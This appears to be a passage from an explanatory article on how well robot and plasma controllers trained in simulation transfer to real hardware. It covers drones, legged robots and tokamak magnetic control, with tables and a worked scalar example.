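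Researchers trained a drone's control policy in simulated winds of random strength and direction, then made five real flights at Fort Devens in Massachusetts. Four followed an E-shaped course and one followed a longer course with more complex turns. To reproduce these flights in the simulator, they estimated the wind by letting the drone hold its altitude without correcting its horizontal position. They took its average drift as the wind velocity, then added artificial turbulence.

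Coursey and colleagues measured safety by the drone's distance from the straight line between waypoints. In training, the drone was supposed to stay within 2 metres of this line. They also considered a corridor of 5 metres, which might be acceptable in practice.

| Course | Setting | Average deviation | Largest deviation | Time outside 2 m | Time outside 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-shaped | Simulation | 0.49 m | 2.00 m | 0% | 0% |
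| E-shaped | Real | 1.18 m | 4.62 m | 15.9% | 0% |
| Longer | Simulation | 0.54 m | 2.04 m | 0.2% | 0% |
| Longer | Real | 1.29 m | 4.99 m | 20.7% | 0% |

The abstract describes the increase in deviation as "around 100%", but the average deviation was about 140 per cent higher on the real flights than in simulation. Whether the transfer succeeded depends on which corridor limit is applied. The drone spent up to a fifth of its time outside the 2-metre limit but never crossed the 5-metre limit, although it came within 2 centimetres of it on the longer course.

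To look for a cause, Coursey and colleagues compared the distribution of each measurement in simulation and in flight. The drone's heading stood out because the drone had always faced the same way in training, while the real drone's autopilot turned it towards the next waypoint. They also trained a neural network on simulated flights to predict the drone's next state. The network's largest errors on the real data came when the drone was flying south and facing the opposite way from the simulated drone.

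The heading clearly explains why the measurements differed, but it may not explain the extra deviation, because Coursey and colleagues observe that the drone did not stray significantly further when flying south. The real drone also had a different airframe and different low-level control software, and the wind was only an estimate. Fixing the heading would have helped separate these causes, but the team could not do this on the real drone. They also did not report flights with the learned policy switched off, so the results do not show how much of the deviation came from the policy and how much from the conventional controller.

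### When the best simulated policy is the worst in flight

Drone racing provides a closer match between simulated and real runs. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), Ferede, Blaha and colleagues tested the policies on a figure-of-eight course of seven gates, using two racing drones, one with 3-inch and one with 5-inch propellers. They flew each policy three times for 12 seconds, then repeated every flight in the simulator from the same starting state. They scored both versions with the training reward, which mainly measures progress towards the next gate.

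The simulator's parameters were fitted to data from manual flights of each drone. For each drone, one policy was trained on the fitted values alone. Others were trained with every value varied at random by up to 10, 20 or 30 per cent, a form of domain randomisation. A general policy was trained on ranges wide enough to cover both drones. The table gives the average score over the three flights.

| Variation in training | 3-inch, simulated | 3-inch, real | 5-inch, simulated | 5-inch, real |
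|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 8.1 | 99.3 | 13.0 |
| 10% | 78.0 | 59.7 | 95.4 | 72.2 |
| 20% | 69.7 | 55.6 | 89.6 | 71.3 |
| 30% | 60.6 | 53.6 | 74.1 | 62.9 |
| General policy | 69.8 | 49.3 | 77.5 | 61.1 |

On both drones, the policy trained without variation had the best score in simulation and by far the worst in flight. On the 5-inch drone, it passed 59 or 60 gates in simulation but only 8 to 13 in reality. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2026) calls such a reversal a "performance flip" and describes it as a recurring problem in racing, but adds no new experiments.

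The simulator ranked the policies with 10, 20 and 30 per cent variation in the same order as the real flights did, on both drones, but it did not predict the sudden collapse of the policy with no variation. The simulated crash rate would not have revealed the collapse either. Over 1,000 simulated episodes on the 3-inch drone, the policy without variation crashed in 0.6 per cent and the general policy in 5.4 per cent, yet of the two, only the general policy could fly the real drone.

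On the 3-inch drone, the policy with 30 per cent variation had the smallest gap between simulation and reality, with a drop of 7 points. The score of the policy with 10 per cent variation dropped by 18 points but was still higher in reality. On the 5-inch drone, the 10 per cent policy had the highest real reward, but the 20 per cent policy passed more gates, so the choice of best policy also depends on the measure.

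Three flights are a small sample, but their results agree closely. The scores of each policy trained with variation stayed within about 1 point of each other, even though the battery was full for the first flight and nearly empty for the last. The tests do not show which fitted value was wrong, or whether the simulator lacked some mechanism.

A fitted simulator does not always need this kind of variation. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) suspended legged robots in the air, recorded their legs swinging at increasing frequencies, and fitted the friction, damping, inertia and delay of the joints to the recordings. They report reliable transfer to three main robots and ten others without randomising these values, though they did vary the terrain, ground friction and pushes in simulation.

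### What successful transfers can and cannot show

Other drones have transferred well. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), a racing drone succeeded every time on three tracks, both in a partly simulated test and in the real world, but its real laps took 16 to 23 per cent longer. The partly simulated test combined the real drone's dynamics with computer-generated depth images, so it checked less of the simulator than a fully simulated test would have.

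A simulator is more useful if it also predicts failures. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a drone that crossed indoor obstacle courses in 14 of 17 flights. As in simulation, it did best among simple poles and worse among plants, screens and block towers. Both crashes in the densest arena happened in cluttered spots, where the simulated drone had also tended to crash.

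A controller can keep working in conditions outside its training range. The racing drone in *SkyDreamer* (2025) flew 75 real laps without a crash. During one flight its battery was failing, and by the final lap its maximum motor speed had dropped to 2,200 radians per second, below the training range of 2,480 to 3,720. The drone slowed down but kept flying.

In both these successes and the failures on other machines, the policies had already done well in a simulator before anyone ran them on hardware. Ferede and colleagues, for example, flew only the networks that had performed well in simulation. This is sensible, since a crash can destroy a drone, but such tests cannot reveal a good policy that the simulator scored too low.

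A gap measured with one policy may also be a poor guide to the gap for another. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drone-racing policies in the same simulator with the same random variation. One earned rewards for progress along the track, the other mainly for passing gates and finishing laps ahead of an opponent. Neither crashed in the simulated comparison. On the real drones, average speed differed from simulation by 0.76 metres per second for the progress policy and 0.43 for the competitive one, and the progress policy also crashed more often. The test included only three races on each track, and the two policies raced against each other, so one drone's behaviour could affect the other's result.

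Failures on hardware can also be hard to learn from. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes an attempt to correct a simulator with recordings from Digit, a humanoid robot. Digit fell when it tried to walk backwards, so the recordings contained no valid backward walking. The corrected simulator could not reproduce the falls, and policies trained further in it failed on the robot in the same way as the original policy.

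## How far can training prepare a controller for what its simulator misses?

A simulator can contain a wrong value for something it models, such as the strength of a motor, or it can leave out an effect, such as a delay in the sensors. In the lecture notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, Shi calls these parametric and non-parametric mismatches. In either case, engineers can use measurements to bring the simulator closer to the machine, or train a policy that tolerates the difference. Most projects do both. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend reducing the reality gap as far as possible, training the policy to cope with what remains, testing it on the machine, then adjusting the simulator and training again.

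### Fitting the simulator to the machine

The result of system identification depends heavily on what the machine was doing when engineers recorded it. In the scalar system from the worked example, x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + b·u(t), a recording without commands reveals nothing about the motor strength b, because x then moves in the same way for every b. If each step also contains a random disturbance with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the best estimate of b is

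σ / √( Σₜ u(t)² )

so commands twice as large halve the error. The inverse square of this standard error, Σu²/σ², is the Fisher information, a general measure of how much a set of data reveals about an unknown parameter.

Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, used Fisher information to plan experiments on two robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree G1. Their procedure has four steps:

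1. Record the robot as it moves under existing policies.
2. Replay the recorded commands in many simulators with different masses, inertias and motor characteristics, and search for the values that best reproduce the motion over several steps.
3. Use these provisional values to calculate which further commands would be most informative.
4. Run those commands on the robot and repeat the fit.

Policies trained with the resulting parameters outperformed the baselines by 42 to 63 per cent on the real robots. The tests included precise jumps by a Go2 carrying about a third of its own weight.

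Bjelonic and colleagues recorded legged robots hanging in the air and needed sequences of only 20 to 60 seconds. For a typical robot they fitted 49 parameters, four for each of 12 joints and one shared delay. One of their robots, ANYmal, then used 32 per cent less energy for the distance it covered than with earlier methods, due to both the fit and a new reward that penalised energy losses. The recordings alone could not determine the inertia, the damping and the joint controllers' gains, because multiplying all three by the same number leaves the motion unchanged, so they fixed the gains at known values.

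If the simulator's equations lack a mechanism, engineers can train a neural network to supply a correction. They replay commands recorded on the real system in the simulator and train the network to predict the difference between each simulated state and the recorded one. They then train the policy in the corrected simulator. Some versions correct the command sent to the simulator instead of the state it predicts.

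He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, give two examples on real robots. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the equations for ANYmal's motors with a neural network, and the resulting policies, including one for getting up after a fall, transferred without further training. ASAP, a 2025 method, used real runs of a G1 humanoid to learn a correction to the commands, then used that correction to improve agile whole-body movements.

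Sobanbabu and colleagues warn that such networks can overfit to the recorded tasks. Because a network is fitted only to the recordings, its correction may be badly wrong outside them. By contrast, a corrected mass remains correct at unrecorded speeds because the equations of motion still hold.

### Training on many simulators at once

Domain randomisation assumes that some simulator error will remain. Engineers choose which parameters to vary and over what ranges. At the start of each episode, the program draws a value for each of these parameters, and the policy trains in the resulting simulator. Over many episodes, training favours the policy with the best average score. Most projects keep the values constant within an episode. Muratore and colleagues point out that changing the size of stacked cubes at every step would make the cubes appear to move.

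Robust training uses the same kind of range but optimises the worst result in it. If ξ stands for the simulator's parameters, p for the distribution from which the program draws them, Ξ for the set of values it considers possible and J(π, ξ) for the expected return of policy π, the two objectives are

average return: max_π E_{ξ∼p} [ J(π, ξ) ]

worst-case return: max_π min_{ξ∈Ξ} J(π, ξ)

In the scalar system, suppose that b may lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2. With the command u = −k·x, each step multiplies the error by 1.2 − b·k. The size of this factor is greatest at one end of the range, where it is either 1.2 − 0.5k for the weakest motor or 2k − 1.2 for the strongest. Raising k reduces the first and increases the second, so the worst case is smallest when the two are equal, at k = 0.96. Each step then shrinks the error to at most 0.72 of its previous size.

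The table compares this gain with the gain that is best for b = 1 and the gain that is best on average when every b in the range is equally likely. The penalty is the sum of x², starting from x = 1, so its lowest possible value is 1.

| Objective | Gain k | Penalty at b = 1 | Average penalty | Worst penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at b = 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| Best on average | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 2.33 |
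| Best worst case | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.26 | 2.08 |

Robustness sacrifices little performance here. At b = 1, a gain of 0.96 multiplies the error by 0.24 per step, compared with 0 for the nominal optimum, but it works across the whole range. However, stability requires b·k to lie between 0.2 and 2.2, so no fixed gain can cover a range whose strongest motor is 11 or more times as strong as its weakest.

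For larger problems the worst case is hard to compute. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, consider every transition model within a total variation distance ρ of a nominal one. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The robust version satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · min_P E_{s′∼P} [ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) ]

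where the minimum runs over all the permitted distributions P of the next state. Every update therefore contains its own search for the worst model, although the data come only from the nominal one. Panaganti and colleagues rewrite the search so that nominal data are enough. Their formulation also allows a different worst model for each state and action. The motor could be strong in one state and weak in the next, which no real motor would be, and guarding against such combinations can make the policy more cautious than it needs to be.

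Practical methods usually approximate the worst case. According to He and Xu, EPOpt samples a set of simulators and trains on those with the lowest scores, while robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains a second policy to push the robot off balance. Muratore and colleagues caution that an adversary that is too strong can make the task impossible to learn.

Which objective is better depends partly on how much data the engineers have. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied linear systems whose parameters an engineer estimates from experiments. In one of their examples, the state grows by 5 per cent per step without control, but the estimate is 1 per cent. A controller designed for the estimate, with a heavy penalty on control effort, has a gain of only 0.0424, so the real state still grows by about 0.8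 per cent per step. A worst-case design over a suitable range that includes the true value stabilises the system.

Fujinami and colleagues proved that averaging over a well-chosen region around the estimate improves the controller at the best possible rate as data accumulate. Their bound for worst-case design is looser, but it can hold with less data. In numerical tests with 500 random seeds, both methods stabilised the system after fewer experiments than a design that treated the estimate as exact. The proofs assume that the real system has the same equations as the model and differs only in its parameters. Fujinami and colleagues leave other kinds of error as an open problem.

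### A robust gain and a missing delay

The scalar system shows why that assumption matters. Suppose training produces the robust gain, k = 0.96, but readings on the real machine arrive one step late. The worked example showed that with this delay the system is stable only if b·k lies between 0.2 and 1. At b = 1 the product is 0.96 and the swings shrink by only 2 per cent per step, while at b = 1.5 it is 1.44 and they grow by 20 per cent per step. The controller fails for every b above 1.04, which is nearly two thirds of the range it was designed to handle.

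Training on a wider range of b does not necessarily help. For b between 0.25 and 2.25, for example, the gain with the best worst-case performance is still 0.96. Including the delay does help. If the simulators cover b from 0.5 to 2, both with and without a late reading, the gain must lie between 0.4 and 0.5 to be stable in every case, and the best choice is about 0.47. This controller is slow. In the least favourable cases, the error eventually shrinks by only about 3 per cent per step. If the real machine has b = 1 and no delay, 73 per cent of the error remains after each step, compared with 24 per cent for a gain of 0.96.

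Real robots have shown the same dependence on what the simulator includes. He and Xu describe a 2018 project by Tan and colleagues in which randomised dynamics alone did not get a four-legged robot to walk. The team first had to improve the model of the robot's motors, and then randomised the remaining uncertainty.

Random disturbances offer broader protection because they do not represent any single parameter. Many projects push the simulated robot at random, and *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) adds perturbations to the torques at its joints. However, practice against random pushes may not prepare a policy for a delay, which distorts the response to every command in the same way, whereas a random push is unrelated to the controller's last command.

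### How wide should the ranges be?

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied what helps learned drone controllers transfer to real flight. They measured four parameters of the Crazyflie, a tiny four-propeller drone, and trained a policy on the measured values. On a real figure-of-eight course with a top speed of 1.6 metres per second, the drone stayed within 2.8 centimetres of its target on average. They then trained policies with one parameter deliberately set 30 per cent too high in the simulator, some with randomisation and some without. They also trained policies with randomisation around the correct measurement. The table gives the average errors in flight.

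| Parameter | 30% too high | 30% too high, varied by 30% | Measured, varied by 10% | Measured, varied by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Failed | Failed | 4.1 cm | 6.6 cm |
| Inertia | 4.1 cm | 4.6 cm | 3.6 cm | 5.3 cm |
| Motor response time | 3.6 cm | 4.4 cm | 4.0 cm | 5.7 cm |
| Thrust coefficient | 10.7 cm | 3.5 cm | 3.4 cm | 5.0 cm |

Randomisation almost cancelled the effect of errors in the thrust coefficient, which relates propeller speed to lift. It didn't help with errors in inertia or motor response, but these had little effect to begin with. When the simulator used the wrong mass, the drone failed even with randomisation, although the training range of 30 per cent either side of the wrong value just included the true mass. Training on a range that includes the real machine's values is therefore not always enough. When the measurements were right, every kind of randomisation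 made the flight less accurate.

This seems to contradict the racing results of Ferede and colleagues, whose policies collapsed in flight unless training included some variation. The results probably differ because the two teams tested different situations. Ferede and colleagues estimated their parameters from manual flights and then raced at average speeds of 6 to 9 metres per second, where small errors in a motor model have more effect. Chen and colleagues flew slowly, measured their parameters carefully and rewarded smooth commands. They also flew only one policy, chosen at random from three training runs, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

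Wide ranges also slowed drones in racing. When Ferede and colleagues increased the variation from 10 to 30 per cent, the average real speed fell by 10 per cent on the smaller drone and 19 per cent on the larger one. Even with 30 per cent variation, policies trained for one drone crashed in at least 99.8 per cent of simulated episodes on the other, because some parameters of the two drones differed by more than that.

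Ranges can also be too narrow. In the humanoid study with joint perturbations, the typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones. Errors in sideways movement and turning hardly changed. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) also found that, in simulated walking and spinning tasks, a little variation often improved transfer and more could undo the gain. The best amount depended on the task and the training algorithm.

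The decline has two causes. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wider family of simulators is harder to learn, so the same amount of training may produce a worse policy. The policy may also become too cautious. If it cannot distinguish a weak motor from a strong one, it must choose commands that are acceptable for both, even on a machine that could safely do more.

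Some projects let the training program set the ranges. *Physical AI* describes automatic domain randomisation, in which the program widens a range each time the policy performs well enough within it. This spares the engineers some guesswork and gives the policy easier problems first. However, the final ranges reflect how much variation the policy can handle, which may be more or less than the real machine requires.

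### Inferring the dynamics during a run

A policy that could work out which machine it was driving would not need to compromise. In the scalar system this takes one step. The controller issues a command, reads the new position and calculates

b = ( x(t+1) − 1.2·x(t) ) / u(t)

It can then set k = 1.2/b and reach the target at the next step, whatever the strength of the motor.

For a real robot no such formula is available, so engineers train a network to do the equivalent. In the usual procedure, as Shi describes it, a "teacher" policy learns in simulation with the true parameters as an extra input. A "student" policy then learns to copy the teacher using only what the real robot can supply, such as its recent joint angles and commands. Only the student runs on the robot. In a variant called rapid motor adaptation, the student learns to reproduce a compressed summary of the parameters instead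 of the teacher's commands. This method adapted within a fraction of a second on a four-legged Unitree A1, according to He and Xu. They also describe a policy that used its history of observations and actions to walk the humanoid Digit outdoors and handle disturbances, with no change to its weights.

These methods assume that recent data is enough to identify the relevant parameters, and that the machine resembles one of the training simulators. An effect missing from the simulators can make both assumptions false. If readings in the scalar system arrive one step late, the reading that follows the first command doesn't yet reflect it, and the formula gives b = 0. A controller built for values between 0.5 and 2 would probably estimate b as 0.5 and raise its gain to 2.4. With the delay and a true b of 1, any gain above 1 is unstable.

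Giving a controller more information does not always help, even in simulation. Ferede and colleagues gave their racing policy up to three of its recent actions or states and, in another version, the drone's true parameters. None of these inputs clearly improved its score, so the researchers left them out. Since even the true parameters did not clearly help, the problem was probably in the training rather than the difficulty of inferring the parameters. Ferede and colleagues suggest that longer training or different settings might change the result.

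### Adding data from the real machine

Fine-tuning trains a finished policy further on data from the hardware. He and Xu cite a 2019 grasping system called RCAN, which picked up real objects in 70 per cent of attempts after training in simulation alone. Fine-tuning on 5,000 real grasps raised this to 91 per cent, similar to the rate of a system trained on 580,000 real attempts. A small amount of real data can therefore have a large effect on a policy trained mostly in simulation. But fine-tuning can overwrite abilities the policy learned earlier. If the real data cover only ordinary conditions, the policy might lose some of its skill at recovering from rare ones.

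In mixed training, or co-training, the policy learns from simulated and real data together. For a policy that copies demonstrations, the training program minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

L = α·L_sim + (1 − α)·L_real

The weight α sets the influence of the simulated examples. According to *Physical AI*, a 2025 study by Maddukuri and colleagues found that adding simulated data improved real-world performance by 38 per cent on average across tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid. The benefit persisted when the team had 400 real demonstrations. In a separate study of pushing, mixing simulated and real data worked better than training in simulation first and fine-tuning afterwards. Fine-tuning a policy that had already learned from both kinds of data did not consistently help.

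The best mixed policies could distinguish simulated inputs from real ones, and a modest visual difference between the two improved the results. The same command can have different effects in simulation and in the real world, so a policy that can distinguish them can learn the right response for each.

These studies mostly concern robots that learn to handle objects by imitating people, so the percentages may not apply to a controller that learns by trial and error and issues a hundred or more commands per second. Real data also have gaps. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* that every hour of recording requires hardware, an operator and someone to reset the scene, and that examples of failure and recovery remain scarce. A simulator's errors can do the most harm in those situations.

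### Better simulators or broader training?

Researchers disagree about whether to focus on broader training or more accurate simulators. Muratore and colleagues argue for broader training and describe a consensus that more accurate simulators alone will not close the gap between simulation and reality. A simulator remains an approximation however well engineers identify its parameters. In 1997, Jakobi proposed that a controller that performs reliably under enough simulated noise will transfer even from an inaccurate simulator. The strongest recent support for broader training comes from the drone races of Ferede and colleagues, where fitting the simulator to each drone was not enough.

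The strongest evidence for improving simulators comes from Bjelonic and colleagues, whose policies ran on 13 robots after training without randomised joint dynamics. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that randomisation is a poor substitute for a measurement engineers could easily make. However, Aljalbout and colleagues cite evidence that a model accurate where good policies operate produces better control than one equally accurate everywhere.

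Both sides combine methods. Bjelonic and colleagues still varied conditions such as the terrain, and Ferede and colleagues centred their most successful ranges on fitted values. For precise tasks, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends identifying the important dynamics first, randomising around the remaining uncertainty, and then testing the policy with parameters and delays not used in training.

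The last step matters because better measurements can make a controller more vulnerable to something the model omits. Suppose engineers narrow the range of b in the scalar system from 0.5–2 to 0.9–1.1. The gain with the best worst case rises from 0.96 to 1.2, and the largest error factor falls from 0.72 to 0.12, a large improvement if the model is otherwise right. But with an unmodelled delay, a gain of 1.2 is unstable throughout the new range, while 0.96 is stable for most of it.

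No experiment has yet established how much each method contributes. He and Xu observe that this would require comparisons that change one method at a time. They graded 185 papers on all kinds of transfer in robot learning. In 145, the experiments isolated the component that was supposed to help, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication.

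## How well do controllers trained on plasma theory work on real plasma?

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research. Its magnetic fields hold plasma away from the vessel walls. Plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms. Each run, called a shot, lasts only a few seconds. Tokamak time is scarce and a badly controlled shot can damage the machine, so a controller cannot learn by trial and error on real plasma. Engineers have to train it in a simulator, which they can build from theory or from recordings of earlier shots.

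Researchers often stretch the plasma vertically because a tall plasma holds its heat better. But a tall plasma is unstable. If it drifts up or down, magnetic forces push it further in that direction. In one demanding test at TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, the drift had a growth rate of more than 1,400 per second. The controller sent 10,000 commands a second, so an uncorrected drift would have grown by about 15 per cent between commands. That is close to the 20 per cent per step in the scalar system x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + b·u(t). If the controller fails, the plasma can hit the wall and lose its energy and current within moments, which researchers call a disruption.

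### What the theory covers

The simulators for magnetic control solve the Grad–Shafranov equation, which describes a plasma in force balance. At every point, the magnetic force cancels the outward push of the plasma's pressure. The equation assumes that the plasma looks the same all the way round the doughnut, so two coordinates are enough: the distance R from the central axis and the height Z. The unknown is the magnetic flux ψ(R, Z), whose contours form nested rings. The outermost closed contour is the boundary of the plasma. Inside it,

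R · ∂/∂R( (1/R) · ∂ψ/∂R ) + ∂²ψ/∂Z² = −μ₀R² · dp/dψ − F · dF/dψ

Here p is the pressure, F is R times the magnetic field that runs the long way round the doughnut, and μ₀ is a physical constant. Given the coil currents and the two functions p(ψ) and F(ψ), a computer can calculate the plasma's shape. The equation does not determine those two functions, which depend on how heat, particles and current spread through the plasma. Physicists call this spreading transport, and they find it much harder to predict.

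TCV's simulator does not model transport. It represents the two functions as simple polynomials that depend on the total plasma current and two adjustable numbers, one for the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure and one for how strongly the current concentrates at the centre. It then calculates how the total current changes over time, using a circuit equation with a single resistance for the whole plasma.

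Even this simplified theory takes a long time to compute. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports that simulating a ten-thousandth of a second typically took about two seconds during training. At that rate, one second of plasma takes over five hours to simulate, whereas a cart simulator runs faster than real time.

### From the simulator to TCV

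In 2022, a team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center demonstrated a policy that was trained in simulation and ran all 19 of the TCV tokamak's control coils with no further training on the real machine. The policy read 92 magnetic measurements and set the coil voltages directly. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed control to the policy at a set time.

In the basic test, the policy had to raise the plasma current, stretch the plasma, move it by 10 centimetres, give it an X-point and return it to its starting condition. An X-point is a place where the boundary crosses itself, which lets researchers direct escaping heat to a chosen part of the wall. The boundary was typically off by 0.75 centimetres and the current by 0.62 kiloamperes, within the targets of 2 centimetres and 5 kiloamperes. The team also produced several more difficult shapes and held two separate plasmas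 in the vessel for a fifth of a second.

After each shot, the team calculated the plasma's boundary, which is not measured directly, by finding the solution of the Grad–Shafranov equation that best fitted the magnetic measurements. This calculation usually agrees with camera images to about 1 centimetre, so 0.75 centimetres is about the smallest error the method can establish. It also assumes the same force balance as the simulator, so a mistake in that assumption could go unnoticed in both.

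To help the policy transfer, the team measured the noise and delay of the sensors during a steady plasma and added both to the simulator, along with the delay and voltage offset of the power supplies. They also used domain randomisation, drawing new values in each episode for the plasma's resistance, its pressure and the concentration of its current, from ranges based on past experiments. The policy did not receive these values, so it had to work across the full ranges.

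Where the team knew the simulator was unreliable and could not correct it, they lowered the reward or ended the episode with a large penalty, so the policy learned to avoid those regions. They called this last precaution "learned-region avoidance".

TCV's power supplies can stick and deliver no current for some time if the controller commands too little voltage when the current in a coil changes direction. The team found this hard to model, so they penalised coil currents near zero. The policy learned to command a high voltage whenever a current had to change direction, which carried it quickly through the range where the supply might stick. This method worked without simulating the fault, but the engineers had to know where the fault occurred, so it offers no protection against errors that nobody has noticed.

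### Steady errors and the risk of memory

Some quantities, including the plasma's elongation, settled slightly away from their targets. The scalar system shows how this can happen. Suppose the real machine adds a constant push d that the simulator lacks:

x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + b·u(t) + d

With the command u = −k·x, the system comes to rest at x = d/(b·k − 0.2), which is 2d for b = 1 and k = 0.7. The command is proportional to the error x, so it can keep canceling the push only if some error remains. Conventional controllers remove this remaining error by adding a multiple of the sum of past errors to the command. The sum stops changing only when x is zero, so the system can come to rest only at the target.

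The 2022 policy could not do this because its network used only the current inputs. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could learn to do so, but both the 2022 team and Tracey and colleagues warn that it may overfit to the simulator. Its memory lets it respond to patterns that develop over many steps, including patterns that exist only in the simulation.

Tracey and colleagues therefore kept the network without memory but gave it an extra input, the average error in the plasma current up to that point. In simulation, this greatly reduced the steady error in the current but slightly increased errors in the shape. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a similar remedy on another machine. Its learned policy controlled the plasma's height over multiple shots, with a sum of past errors added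 outside the network to compensate for the mismatch between training and reality.

### Better simulated scores at TCV

Tracey and colleagues also made the reward stricter, giving a policy full reward only for a perfect match. They compared simulated and real shots on two tasks. In one, the policy held a simple shape steady for a second. In the other, it formed a "snowflake", a shape with two X-points, and brought the points together. The table gives the typical error in the boundary for the steady shape and in the position of the X-points for the snowflake.

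| Task | Policy | Simulation | TCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady shape | From the earlier work | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Steady shape | Improved training software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Steady shape | Improved software, stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |
| Snowflake | From the earlier work | 3.46 cm | 3.66 cm |
| Snowflake | Stricter reward | 0.27 cm | 1.74 cm |

For the steady shape, the stricter reward halved the simulated error but increased the real error from 0.70 to 0.86 centimetres. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the training range and that the stricter policy was less robust to this. The error started small and grew during the shot, which is consistent with the effects of a wrong resistance accumulating. However, each real result comes from a single shot, so the difference could also reflect ordinary variation between shots.

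The snowflake policy is harder to judge. Its performance gap was much larger than its predecessor's, yet its real error, 1.74 centimetres, was less than half as large. That error covers only the period in which the plasma was under control. The plasma began to oscillate vertically, the swings grew until the controller lost control of the plasma, and the shot ended in a disruption 0.58 seconds after the handover. Tracey and colleagues conclude that the difference between simulation and hardware will soon matter more than any further improvement in simulated accuracy.

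### Pressure at DIII-D

Operators of DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, heat the plasma with powerful beams of neutral atoms, which raises its pressure and changes the force balance. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a policy trained in simulation could hold the plasma's shape under these conditions. Their policy replaced the conventional shape controller and sent commands to 18 coils 4,000 times a second. They trained it in NSFsim, a simulator that combines the Grad–Shafranov equation with a simplified model of transport.

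The first controllers trained on simulated plasmas with a wide range of starting temperatures. The simulator left out the heating beams to save computing time, so each plasma cooled during the episode. As a result, the controllers trained mostly at low pressure, although the real beams could keep the pressure high for seconds.

On DIII-D, the errors grew with pressure. Errors in the position of the plasma's boundary and centre stayed below 2 centimetres while the normalised pressure, a standard measure of plasma pressure relative to the magnetic field, was below about 0.5 to 0.7. In one three-second test with stronger heating than in the reference shot, the policy kept the centre of the plasma in place, but the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to the higher pressure and to total coil currents that were 15 per cent too low. The plasma swelled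 because the field around it was too weak for its pressure.

Another shot gives better evidence that the heating was responsible. The controller had trained on shots with only brief 2-megawatt pulses from the beams, but in this shot the beams supplied a steady 7.5 megawatts. The controller kept control with larger errors than usual, and those errors disappeared when the operators switched the beams off. The policy did not change, so the change in the plasma must have caused most of the difference.

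For the next set of controllers, Subbotin and colleagues started from measured profiles of temperature and density. In each training episode, they multiplied these profiles by a random factor of up to 4 and then held them constant. This was less realistic than letting the plasma cool, but it let the controllers practise at high pressure for whole episodes. On the real machine, the controllers kept errors within about 1.5 centimetres for the boundary and 1 centimetre for the centre. The errors no longer grew with pressure, and changes in beam power had no visible effect.

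Besides having fixed profiles, the later controllers trained on more recorded plasma states (2,230, compared with 119 and 1,898 for the first two) and used fewer sensors and a different reference shot. The number of states alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, since the controller trained on 1,898 states had nearly as many as the later ones and its errors still grew with pressure. But Subbotin and colleagues did not train two controllers that differed only in their pressure profiles, so the other changes may have contributed.

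Over 11 shots, the later controllers still misplaced the X-point, usually by about 0.4 centimetres horizontally and about 4 centimetres vertically. Its position depends on a delicate balance between the coils' magnetic field and the plasma's, so it is sensitive to the current near the plasma's edge. Training did not control how that current was distributed. The errors clustered around one value, which suggests a consistent fault in the model rather than random disturbances. An average over the whole boundary would hide most of this error, because the X-point is only a small part of the boundary.

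### Missing sensors and a second simulator

Magnetic sensors in a tokamak often fail, and a policy that reads them directly may then receive inputs unlike any in its training. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, prepared a policy for such failures at DIII-D by switching off sensors at random. At the start of each simulated episode, each of 114 sensors had a 30 per cent chance of failing. The program replaced a failed sensor's reading with that sensor's average value for the rest of the episode. The policy received no list of the failed sensors.

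Sorokin and colleagues then compared several failure rates in simulation. They based the tests on the 33 sensors that were actually unavailable at DIII-D, 29 per cent of the total, and tested each policy on 120 plasma shapes.

| Sensors masked in training | Average boundary error | Average X-point error |
|---|---|---|
| The same 33 every time | 3.4 cm | 2.0 cm |
| 30% at random | 4.1 cm | 2.6 cm |

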